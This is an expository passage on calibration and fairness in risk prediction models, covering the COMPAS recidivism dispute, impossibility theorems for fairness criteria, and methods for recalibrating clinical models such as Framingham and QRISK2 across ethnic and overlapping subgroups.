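Pfohl and colleagues ask how to interpret a difference between groups when the recorded outcome is sound and the data represent the population. They consider the best possible model, one that returns the true probability of the event given the information it has. Even this model's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity usually vary between groups, because the groups have different mixes of risk.

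Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of either 5% or 30%, and doctors treat people whose risk is at least 10%. In a group where 20% of people have the higher risk, the model identifies 60% of those who will have the event. In a group where half have the higher risk, it identifies 86%, even though the model is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

Even the best possible model can be miscalibrated in some groups, depending on how the groups differ and whether the model uses group membership. The table covers models that do not use group membership.

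| How the groups differ | Calibrated in every group? | Equal sensitivity and specificity? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors are more common in one group, but they imply the same risk in both | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The same risk factors imply different risks | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The disease is more common in one group, but its symptoms are the same | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| The disease is equally common, but its symptoms differ | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

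If the model does use group membership, the best possible version is calibrated in every group in all four situations, but equal sensitivity and specificity are no longer guaranteed in any of them.

A difference in sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that a model is unfair. A difference in calibration is better evidence, because it means that more accurate predictions are possible for at least one group. Sometimes a model shows both differences. The race-neutral colorectal cancer model missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group, although recurrence was more common in those groups. A well-calibrated model would usually miss a smaller share in a group with higher risk, so the mix of risks does not explain the gap.

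Calibration in every group is still a lenient test, because a model that gave everyone their group's base rate would pass it.

To test whether the mix of patients explains a difference in performance, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population so that its risk factors match those of one group, then compare the model's performance in the reweighted population and in that group. If the results agree, the mix of risk factors can account for the difference. But a poor model that doesn't use group membership can also pass this check, since it may be equally wrong about similar people in every group.

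They tried their methods on census data from California. When they predicted who had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. The model without race and ethnicity was miscalibrated to different degrees across groups, although the errors looked small on a calibration plot. Adding race and ethnicity helped less when they predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Even with race and ethnicity included, that model remained miscalibrated for the small "Other" category, and only a separate model for each group reduced the error.

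## Recidivism scores for Black and White defendants

Pfohl and colleagues treat unequal calibration as better evidence against a model than unequal sensitivity. Journalists and criminologists had already disagreed over which of the two mattered more in 2016, when they analysed the same scores from a Florida county and came to opposite conclusions about racial bias. The scores estimated the risk of recidivism, the chance that a person will commit another crime. In practice, this means the chance that police will arrest them again.

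### A test from college admissions

The researchers who defended the scores used a method from educational testing. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American researchers wanted to know whether admission tests were unfair to Black students. T. Anne Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased if its predictions for members of a group were consistently too high or too low. She compared scores on the SAT, a college admission test, with the grades of Black and White students at three integrated colleges. She found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines at two colleges in the east. At the third, in the southwest, the SAT predicted better grades for Black students than they earned. Skeem and Lowenkamp, whose study of federal offenders is described below, cite the journal version, *Test Bias* (1968).

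For a yes-or-no outcome such as rearrest, the test is a logistic regression like the interaction tests for the heart transplant models, with the score in place of the linear predictor:

logit P(Y=1) = a + b × score + c × G + d × (G × score)

G is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a White person, and d is the difference between the two groups' slopes. If d is close to 0, the analyst drops the last term, and c is then the difference between the groups' intercepts. If the last term stays in, c compares the groups only at a score of 0, which many scales don't include. If c and d are both 0, a given score means the same risk in both groups.

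A raw score, unlike the linear predictor, is not on the log-odds scale, so b has no ideal value. Cleary's test compares the groups only with each other, while a calibration regression also compares each group with the model's predicted risk. If people read a score as a 20% risk and 40% of the defendants with that score reoffend in each group, the score passes Cleary's test, but its calibration intercept would be about 1.

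Converting the score into a risk along a straight line on the log-odds scale changes both groups' slopes in the same proportion, so the ratio of the slopes in Cleary's regression equals the ratio of the calibration slopes. The coefficient c is in log odds whatever the units of the score, and it equals the gap between the groups' calibration intercepts if both groups have a calibration slope of 1.

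### The Broward County scores

The dispute began in May 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to a news investigation. COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses a questionnaire and a criminal record to produce a score from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched court and jail records for new offences within two years. It counted any medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

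| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

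The false positive rate, in the third row, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants. The false negative rate, in the fourth row, was much higher for White defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

In its reply, Northpointe pointed to the last row of the table, which shows that among people with a medium or high score, about the same share of each group were later rearrested. Researchers call this predictive parity. equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, from the company's later website, maintains that the scales are equally accurate for both groups.

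Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, ran Cleary's test on ProPublica's data. They kept 5,278 Black and White defendants for the analysis of any arrest and 3,967 for violent arrest. COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each group, with c-statistics for any arrest of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for White defendants. The regressions below also include age and sex.

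| Odds ratio | Any arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Black, without the COMPAS score in the model | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| Black, with the score | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Each extra point of the score | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Interaction of race and score | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Each extra point raised the odds of rearrest by 30%, with almost no difference between the groups. Black defendants had 9% higher odds of any arrest than White defendants with the same score, age and sex. Flores and colleagues found no significant difference in slope or intercept and concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias.

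The published log-likelihoods support Flores and colleagues on slopes, with p-values of about 0.8 and 0.9. The evidence on intercepts is less clear. For any arrest, the likelihood ratio test gives p = 0.19, and the odds ratio of 1.09 has an approximate interval of 0.96 to 1.24. For violent arrest, p = 0.02 and the interval is 1.03 to 1.49. Flores and colleagues call this difference insignificant, presumably by a stricter threshold than 0.05. They had criticized ProPublica for giving weight to a p-value of 0.0578 in a sample of over 10,000.

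That p-value came from ProPublica's own interaction test, a Cox model with risk categories instead of points. The rearrest rate in the high category was 3.61 times the rate in the low category for White defendants, and 2.99 times for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently by race. The same coefficients imply that Black defendants were rearrested at a rate 32% higher than White defendants in the low category, 11% higher in the medium category and 9% higher in the high category. The score therefore understated Black defendants' risk of rearrest relative to White defendants' at every level, so any bias in Cleary's sense favoured Black defendants.

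ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* argues the reverse for high scores. After adjusting for age, sex and prior crimes, it found that Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable White defendants. But a judge who relies on the score alone needs to know how often people with that score reoffend, without those adjustments. The models used by Flores and colleagues have the same problem because they adjust for age and sex. Without those adjustments, 35% of low-risk Black defendants in their data were rearrested, compared with 29% of low-risk White defendants. Some of that gap arises because the low-risk category covers four scores and White defendants cluster at the lowest ones.

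ProPublica's error rates and the regressions by Flores and colleagues use the same two-year data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that these data include too many people who reoffended, because ProPublica did not apply its two-year cutoff to them properly. Correcting this mistake lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowers the share of high scorers who are rearrested, but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. On the log-odds scale, the mistake raises the overall intercept by about 0.37. It distorts a comparison between groups only if it affected one group more than the other.

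### The federal instrument

Flores and colleagues studied a few thousand people. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, used a much larger sample to study the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers fill in when an offender begins supervision in the community. The PCRA has 15 items on criminal history, work and education, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes, and its scores run from 0 to 18.

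The researchers matched each Black offender to a White offender of the same age, sex and type of offence, which left 33,074 of the 48,475 eligible offenders. They followed everyone for at least a year. Because tiny differences become statistically significant in samples this large, they required a p-value below 0.001, which corresponds to a chi-squared statistic above 10.8.

| Chi-squared statistic | Any arrest | Violent arrest |
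|---|---|---|
| Difference in slope, matched sample | 10.64 | 0.28 |
| Difference in intercept, matched sample | 9.1 | 16.93 |
| Difference in slope, all eligible offenders | 29.42 | 4.54 |
| Difference in intercept, all eligible offenders | 83.22 | 65.87 |

In the matched sample, only the intercept for violent arrest differed significantly between the groups. White offenders were less likely than Black offenders with the same score to have a violent arrest. The text gives the reduction as 13%, but the relative risk beside it is 0.83, which would be a 17% reduction. Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that there is little evidence of test bias.

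Skeem and Lowenkamp's matched sample shows whether race matters among people of the same age, sex and offence, but the unmatched results are more relevant to probation officers, who supervise everybody. In those results, White offenders had 19% lower odds of any arrest and 26% lower odds of violent arrest than Black offenders with the same score, equivalent to intercept gaps of 0.21 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale. A score that means a 9% risk of violent arrest for Black offenders means about 6.8% for White offenders. Skeem and Lowenkamp reasonably call the slope difference small. Each point raises the odds by about 29%, and the odds ratio for the interaction was 1.04 per point, so the slope is roughly 15% steeper for White offenders.

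As in Broward County, a given score overstates White offenders' risk of violent arrest relative to Black offenders'. Using the PCRA could still disadvantage Black offenders, whose average score in the matched sample was 7.37, compared with 6.23 for White offenders. Criminal history accounted for 66% of the gap. Skeem and Lowenkamp treat the consequences of that gap as a moral question, separate from whether the test is biased.

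### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended and compared their scores, while Northpointe grouped them by score and compared how often they reoffended. ProPublica defended its approach as reflecting the defendants' perspective, since a person who does not reoffend has an interest in not being labelled dangerous. A judge, who knows the score but not the outcome, needs to know what the score predicts.

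Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two kinds of measure are connected:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people above the cutoff who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders below the cutoff.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders above the cutoff.

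The identity follows from counting. Suppose a group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. Of the 500 who reoffend, 300 are above the cutoff. These 300 are 60% of everyone above it, so 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders are also above it, a false positive rate of 40%. In a second group of 1,000 with the same PPV and FNR but a base rate of 30%, 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders are above the cutoff, a false positive rate of 17%.

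To lower the first group's false positive rate to the other group's 17% while keeping its PPV at 0.6, the score would have to miss 74% of the reoffenders in the first group, compared with 40% in the other.

The difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. In Flores's data, the base rates were 52% for Black and 39% for White defendants, and the false positive rates were 42% and 22%. Under the identity, if White defendants had kept their own base rate but had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 25%. When Flores and colleagues raised the cutoff to count only high scores as positive, the false positive rates fell to 14% and 5%, but their ratio grew from 1.9 to 2.9.

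Chouldechova's identity concerns a single cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups**: among people in each group with a score of v, a fraction v have the event.
- **Balance for the negative class**: people who do not have the event have the same average score in both groups.
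- **Balance for the positive class**: people who have the event have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts every outcome perfectly. Similarly, a score can nearly meet all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the event and y the average score of people with it. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p, so

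(1−p) × x + p × y = p

which rearranges to

x / (1−y) = p / (1−p)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. The left side is then the same for both, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1.

Cleary's test does not establish the calibration that the theorem assumes. Equal intercepts and slopes mean that one straight line on the log-odds scale describes both groups. The theorem's first condition also requires the score to be a probability that is correct at every value. COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities, but a county could replace each score with the rearrest rate of the people who receive it. If that rate is the same in both groups, the new score meets the condition and the theorem applies. The proof uses only the averages, so a calibration intercept of 0 in each group is enough to produce the conflict.

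Testing experts had encountered this problem decades earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reports that critics of Cleary objected in the early 1970s that her definition ignored the different false positive and false negative rates that arise when base rates differ. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that her criterion was incompatible with a rival one, which required the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group, unless the test was perfect or the outcome was unrelated to group membership. These are essentially the two exceptions in the later theorem.

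Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that a calibrated score can still satisfy one equal-error condition, such as equal false negative rates, but that no method of achieving this does better than replacing a share of an existing model's predictions at random. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that calibrated scores can sometimes give equal error rates with the same cutoff for everyone.

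An example shows how this fits with Chouldechova's result. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a model gives each member of the first group a risk of either 75% or 33%, and each member of the second either 56% or 18%. In both groups, 60% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders get the higher figure. The scores are calibrated, and with a cutoff of 50% the error rates are equal. But the PPV is 75% in the first group and 56% in the second, so a judge who saw only the label "high risk" would be misled about one group or the other.

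### Calibrated and still discriminatory

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a stronger objection to relying on calibration, one that does not depend on error rates. It describes a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, so it bases its risk estimates on postcode alone and ignores everything else it knows about them, much as American lenders once did when they practised redlining, which is illegal.

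Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 15%. In one neighbourhood, half the applicants have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk, and the bank could tell them apart by income and credit history. Instead it uses only the postcode, so it estimates a 20% risk for everyone. The estimate is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of these applicants would default, but the bank turns them all down, including the half who would have qualified.

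A recidivism score could be manipulated in the same way. Leaving out facts that distinguish low-risk from high-risk members of a group pulls everyone's score towards the group's average, and if that average is above the cutoff, low-risk members can end up above it too. The calibration intercept and slope cannot detect this, because refitting the model without those facts makes its predictions less spread out but leaves the slope at 1. The c-statistic within the group does detect it, and would be 0.5 in the neighbourhood example above. COMPAS had nearly equal c-statistics in both groups, so there is no sign that it was much less informative about Black defendants, but it may still have ignored useful information about everyone.

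*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) warns that if an institution has less useful data about an underrepresented group, a common threshold can also disadvantage that group even when the scores are calibrated and no one intends to discriminate. Forcing equal rates between groups can disadvantage it as well. The paper focuses on the information behind the scores, which suggests collecting better data about people the model describes poorly.

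Corbett-Davies and Goel regard calibration as necessary but not sufficient. Without it, they write, it is unclear how a score "can be said to quantify risk at all", but they also want developers to use all the available predictive information. This is the most convincing position in the dispute, although it leaves open which decisions a court should base on the risk. A false positive in a bail decision can mean weeks in jail, while a high PCRA score may bring more drug treatment as well as more surveillance.

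### Arrest and offending

Every figure so far is based on rearrest, which is a proxy, like medical cost in the care-management algorithm. Rearrest depends on what the police do as well as on what people do. ProPublica counted misdemeanours as well as serious crimes, and officers have a good deal of discretion over arrests for minor offences.

The calibration results depend on whether police are equally likely to arrest Black and White reoffenders. If police were about 1.2 times as likely to arrest a Black reoffender as a White one, low-risk defendants in both groups would have reoffended equally often, despite Black defendants' higher rearrest rate. If the difference in policing were larger, the conclusion would reverse, and the score would overstate Black defendants' risk relative to White defendants'.

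Skeem and Lowenkamp prefer to measure recidivism by arrests for violent crime, where they expect officers' discretion to matter less. They cite surveys in which about 60% of robbery victims describe their attacker as Black, in line with arrest statistics, and self-report studies that find similar racial differences in offending. They also argue that the PCRA's predictions don't depend only on past arrests, because its questions about work, attitudes and substance abuse predict violent arrest even after accounting for criminal history. The PCRA finding is weaker evidence than they suggest, because unemployment or drug use could also attract police attention.

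*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the share of violent crimes leading to an arrest varied substantially by type of crime and by place. For assault and robbery, arrest was generally more likely when the offender was White. One possible explanation in the paper is that police put fewer resources into solving the less serious violent crimes with Black victims. If this difference in arrest rates holds where courts use these scores, violent arrests understate reoffending among Black people more than among White people, and the gap that Skeem and Lowenkamp found at equal scores is too small. But the paper's regressions do not support a simple correction, because the association between race and arrest varied in strength and even direction with the sample of crimes.

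The same paper warns that arrest data can lead to severe underestimates of the risk of reoffending for some offenders, such as sex offenders, whose crimes seldom end in arrest. An instrument could have equal intercepts and slopes for Black and White defendants and still badly underestimate these offenders' risk in both groups.

The direction of the error between Black and White people is harder to check for drug offences, because there is no victim to interview. The typical offender in the PCRA study had a drug conviction.

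## Recalibrating models for many groups at once

When a risk model's predictions are wrong for a group, the easiest remedy is to keep the model and adjust its output. Heart researchers were doing this by 2001, one ethnic group at a time. Newer methods correct predictions for hundreds of overlapping groups at once.

### The Framingham score outside Framingham

The Framingham score predicts coronary heart disease from risk factors such as age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking. Its developers used data from residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, most of whom were white. In 2001 Ralph D'Agostino and colleagues tested the score in more diverse populations. It overpredicted risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, as Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues recount in *Against reflexive recalibration* (2025).

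D'Agostino's group kept the weights and replaced the Framingham averages and event rate with local ones. The score is a Cox model like the kidney equation, and on the same log(−log) scale it can be written as

log(−log(1 − risk)) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + [log(−log S) − b₁m₁ − b₂m₂ − …]

where the b's are the weights, the x's are a person's risk factors, the m's are the average risk factors and S is the baseline survival. Everything in the square brackets is a constant, so replacing S and the m's moves the calibration intercept and cannot change the slope.

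The analyst has to replace both S and the averages. Suppose the average member of a group has a risk of 5%, and the group's risk factors put that person 0.3 above the Framingham average on this scale. If the analyst set S to 0.95 but kept the old averages, the formula would give this person a risk of 6.7% instead of 5%.

Other researchers corrected the score the same way for Indigenous Australians, whose risk it underpredicted, and for people in China. But an adjustment of this general kind can fail. *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes* tested three American diabetes models on 1,401 people in Singapore, of whom 7.8% developed diabetes within 13 years. The Framingham diabetes model predicted 2.0% before recalibration and 16.9% afterwards. Fitting a new constant to the group's own outcomes would have given exactly 7.8%, so the researchers must have derived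 their correction another way.

### Three ethnic groups in west London

British doctors also used the Framingham score, and later QRISK2, which includes ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. Tillin, Hughes and colleagues compared the two scores in *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* (2013), using data from 3,674 people in west London. The participants were aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 1988 and 1991, and 465 had a first heart attack, stroke or related event within ten years. The paper reports predicted risk divided by observed risk, while the table shows observed risk divided by predicted risk.

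| O/E ratio | People | QRISK2 | Framingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| White European men | 1,359 | 1.28 | 1.01 |
| South Asian men | 1,076 | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| African Caribbean men | 307 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| White European women | 444 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| South Asian women | 241 | 1.92 | 2.33 |
| African Caribbean women | 247 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Both scores predicted about half as many events as occurred among South Asian women, or fewer. Only 30 of these women had an event, but by the standard error formula used for the heart transplant models, the QRISK2 ratio of 1.92 is still compatible only with values between about 1.4 and 2.7. (The published intervals are hard to trust. None of them crosses 1, even when the estimate is 0.99.)

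The Framingham figures for South Asian men already include a correction, because Tillin's group multiplied these men's scores by 1.4, as NICE used to recommend. Without it, their O/E ratio would have been about 1.5, against 1.01 for white European men, so the factor was roughly the right size. NICE did not recommend the factor for women, and applying it to South Asian women would have lowered their ratio only to about 1.7.

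The good result for white European men may be due to luck. Tillin and colleagues point out that earlier studies found the Framingham score too high for affluent people and too low for deprived ones, and that their own participants were more deprived than the national average. The error from using an American score may have cancelled the error from ignoring deprivation.

Recalibration would not help much with African Caribbean patients. At the usual threshold of 20%, Framingham identified 9 of the roughly 38 who had an event, and QRISK2 identified 4. The c-statistics for this group were between 0.62 and 0.67, lower than for the other groups. Lowering the Framingham predictions to match the observed risk would correct the average but identify even fewer of the patients who had an event.

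The study is small and old, and all its South Asian and African Caribbean participants were migrants, so the exact ratios may not apply to their children. The newer British scores, QRISK3 and QR4, use more predictors, and their developers checked calibration within subgroups, according to the review *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026).

### An algorithm for overlapping groups

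The London results differ by sex as well as ethnicity. Men made up 82% of the South Asian participants, so a single correction for South Asian patients would mainly reflect men's results and leave women's risk underpredicted. Age, income and migration history could matter in the same way, and combining several characteristics soon produces hundreds of groups.

Noam Barda and colleagues at Clalit Health Services, which insures over half of Israel's population, published a method for this situation in 2021. It adapts multicalibration, an algorithm that computer scientists developed to protect minorities from poor predictions. Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, describe the steps, and the Clalit team's earlier paper, *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (Barda, Riesel and colleagues, 2020), gives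 more detail:

1. The analyst lists the groups to protect and chooses a tolerance, such as one percentage point.
2. For each group, the algorithm compares the average prediction with the proportion of members who had the event.
3. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the algorithm adds it to the prediction of every member.
4. The algorithm goes through the list again, because a correction for one group also changes the averages of any group that shares members with it. It stops when every group is within the tolerance.

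Suppose a model gives 8,000 people a risk of 10% each. Group A has 3,000 men and 1,000 women, and group B has 1,000 men and 3,000 women. The analyst lists four groups: men, women, A and B.

| | Start | After correcting by sex | After correcting by ethnic group | After correcting by sex again | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in group A | 10% | 11.5% | 9.3% | 10.4% | 10% |
| Women in group A | 10% | 18.5% | 16.3% | 15.1% | 14% |
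| Men in group B | 10% | 11.5% | 13.8% | 14.9% | 16% |
| Women in group B | 10% | 18.5% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 20% |

The first correction by sex makes the averages for men and women exactly right. The correction by ethnic group then makes both wrong by 1.1 points, because most women are in group B and most men are in group A. After the second correction by sex, the averages for A and B are wrong by at most 0.6 points, so the algorithm stops.

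The four average risks are now close to correct, but the predictions for women in group A and men in group B are still off by 1.1 points. The algorithm checks only the groups on its list, so an analyst who cares about women in group A has to list them as a separate group.

### A million patients in Israel

The Clalit study applied the method to the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), the older American heart equations, in 1,021,041 patients, and to FRAX, which predicts fractures caused by weak bones, in 1,116,324. It defined subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and required each subgroup to have at least 5,000 members. It calculated the corrections on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%, with 200 bootstrap repetitions for the confidence intervals.

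They reported the calibration intercept as an odds ratio, so 1 is ideal and values above 1 mean underprediction. In their first analysis, after a general adjustment to Israeli conditions, the odds ratios for the whole population were 1.01 for the PCE and 0.99 for FRAX. The subgroups varied much more. The table shows the odds ratios converted to intercepts.

| Calibration intercept | PCE before | PCE after | FRAX before | FRAX after |
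|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of subgroups were below | −0.21 | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| A fifth of subgroups were above | +0.40 | +0.07 | +0.22 | +0.03 |

If the intercept is 0.40, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of about 14%. At least two fifths of the subgroups had intercepts outside the range from −0.21 to +0.40, although the average prediction for the whole population was almost exactly right. In the published version, the algorithm reduced the variance of the odds ratios across subgroups by 98.8% for the PCE and 94.3% for FRAX.

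Tseng and colleagues report that the odds ratio fell from 1.247 to 1.039 for the PCE and from 1.076 to 1.001 for FRAX. These are probably averages across subgroups, since the odds ratios for the whole population were close to 1 from the start.

There is less evidence on slopes. Tseng and colleagues list one calibration slope, 0.876, beside the corrected figure for the PCE. If it also describes the corrected predictions, they were still slightly too extreme. That would be unsurprising, because the algorithm corrects each group's average and is not designed to correct the slope.

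The c-statistic rose by 0.12% for the PCE and 0.31% for FRAX. Correcting each group differently changes how people in different groups rank against each other, and the ranking could improve because the original models had ranked some groups too high or too low as a whole.

The researchers tested the corrections on patients of the same organisation from the same period, which is an easy test. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) ran a harder one, calculating corrections in one population and applying them to others. Their two experiments imitated changes in place and time and the effects of migration. The average error in the subgroups' intercepts fell by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%. The benefit was smaller than in the Clalit study, but most of it remained in the new populations.

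Multiaccuracy is the more precise name for a method that corrects only each group's average prediction. Full multicalibration also divides each group by predicted risk. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* compares predictions with outcomes for, for example, Asian women with a predicted risk of 0 to 10%, and separately for those at 70 to 80%. This method can therefore correct predictions that are too extreme, or a curved error that an intercept and slope would miss.

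### What the remedies cost

Two remedies are simpler than the Clalit algorithm. An analyst can estimate a new intercept for each group, as a separate baseline for each group did in the kidney study, or estimate both a new intercept and a new slope for each group. The table is based on estimating each intercept or slope to within ±0.2. The figure for the slope is also based on a base rate of 9% and predictions as spread out as those of the XGBoost heart transplant model.

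| | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to estimate | One per group | Two per group | One per group, or one per group and risk band |
| Events needed | About 100 per group | About 230 per group | About 100 per group, or per group and risk band |
| Errors corrected | Wrong average | Wrong average, and predictions too extreme or too moderate | Wrong average in every listed group, and with risk bands most other errors |
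| Ranking within a group | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |

Shifting the intercept mainly helps people whose risk is near the group's average. If a group's slope is 0.7 and the risk threshold for treatment is far from that average, predictions near the threshold will still be wrong.

Even this simple remedy is easy to get wrong. Suppose half of a group has a predicted risk of 2% and half has 38%, for an average of 20%, and the observed risk is 30%. The log odds of 30% and 20% differ by 0.54, so an analyst might add 0.54 to everyone's linear predictor, but that would raise the average prediction to only 27%. The correct shift is 0.73, which is the intercept from a logistic regression with the linear predictor as an offset. The gap between the two shifts grows as the predictions become more spread out.

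Multicalibration has a different weakness at low risks, because it adds percentage points. If a group's average prediction is 3 points too low, the correction raises a member's predicted risk of 1% to 4%. An intercept shift that raised the group's average by a similar amount would raise that member's prediction to only about 1.3%. Dividing the group into risk bands reduces this problem but leaves fewer people in each band.

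All three remedies can fit noise. The standard error of a group's intercept is at least 1 divided by the square root of its number of events, so with 25 events it is at least 0.2. A correction estimated from those events makes predictions worse on average unless the group's true intercept is more than about 0.2 from 0. A cautious analyst would apply only part of the correction to such a group. Refitting the slope as well adds a second noisy estimate.

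The minimum of 5,000 members guards against this. Such a group contributes about 3,500 people to the calculation, and at a risk of 10% their observed average is uncertain by about one percentage point. The study of emergency admissions also used a tolerance of one point but allowed groups as small as 0.1% of the sample. In a sample of a million, that is 1,000 people, and the uncertainty is nearly two points, so the algorithm would be adjusting for differences smaller than it could measure. However, a high minimum leaves the smallest minorities without a correction of their own.

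Multicalibration can adjust a model using published averages. At the start of the covid-19 pandemic, Clalit had no patient records to model the risk of death with. Barda and colleagues trained a model to predict severe respiratory infections, then used multicalibration to match its predictions to Chinese death rates by age and sex. They later tested it on 4,179 Israeli patients, of whom 143 had died. Its c-statistic was 0.943, and it was much better calibrated than the unadjusted model. They warn that without individual records nobody can check such a model before doctors start using it.

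All of these remedies also require knowing each new patient's group. When a hospital corrects a model's output by ethnic group, the final predictions depend on ethnicity even if the model leaves it out, so the dispute over race as a predictor applies to recalibration too.

### Diabetes models in Ghanaian, South African and Swedish cohorts

Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, tested the second remedy in three cohorts: 1,607 Ghanaians living in Ghana or abroad, 515 Black South Africans in Soweto and 3,044 people in northern Sweden. They used five existing models to predict dysglycaemia, meaning diabetes or blood sugar high enough to signal a risk of it. Dysglycaemia developed in 17.7% of the Ghanaian cohort, 35.0% of the South African cohort and 27.5% of the Swedish cohort. The O/E ratios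 below are the inverse of the published ones.

| | Ghanaian: O/E | Ghanaian: slope | South African: O/E | South African: slope | Swedish: O/E | Swedish: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Diabetes Risk Model | 11 | 0.58 | 13 | 0.41 | 25 | 0.50 |
| FINDRISK (Finland) | 5.9 | 0.39 | 6.7 | 0.27 | 17 | 0.40 |
| DESIR (France) | 2.1 | 0.42 | 2.6 | 0.24 | 4.0 | 0.29 |
| Framingham, personal | 4.3 | 0.62 | 5.6 | 0.44 | 8.3 | 0.44 |
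| Framingham, clinical | 1.1 | 0.37 | 2.2 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

The researchers expected large errors in level because the models were built to predict or detect diabetes, which is rarer than dysglycaemia. The slopes were also a problem. In Soweto, if the French model gives one person ten times the odds of another, the real odds ratio is about 1.7. The African model, the only one from sub-Saharan Africa, underpredicted most in every cohort, so a model's place of origin was a poor guide to its calibration.

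A new intercept and slope for each cohort brought the O/E ratios and slopes close to 1. This was almost guaranteed, since the researchers appear to have fitted and checked the updates on the same people. The remaining error is more informative. The integrated calibration index, the average distance between predicted risk and the calibration curve, was between 0.5% and 2.3% in Sweden and between 1.2% and 3.4% in Soweto. The index is biased upward in small samples, which probably explains some of the difference, since the Soweto cohort was a sixth the size of the Swedish one.

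After updating, the clinical Framingham model still underestimated risk for people with lower predicted risk in all three cohorts, most of all in Soweto. The updated models were generally more accurate for women than for men among the Ghanaians and Swedes, but not in Soweto. A single intercept and slope for a whole cohort cannot correct either error.

The update could not improve ranking either. The c-statistics were between 0.59 and 0.67 before and after. In Soweto, where a third of people will develop the condition, the updated models predicted the average risk correctly, but they were more useful than offering prevention to everybody only if doctors set the threshold at a risk of about 30% or higher.

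The cohorts differ in more than ethnicity. Follow-up lasted 9.9 years for the Swedes and 6.7 for the others, and the Ghanaians had only a fasting blood test, which misses some cases that the other cohorts' glucose tests would find. The corrections therefore adjust for the study design as well as for the people, so a clinic could not apply the Ghanaian correction to every Ghanaian patient.

### Asking why before adjusting

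Swaminathan and colleagues object to what they call reflexive recalibration, which means adjusting a miscalibrated model without asking why it is miscalibrated. They cite D'Agostino's study as an example because it did not discuss why the score overpredicted for those particular groups. In their view, the practice makes a bad model look good in a journal and can hide a problem that matters to patients.

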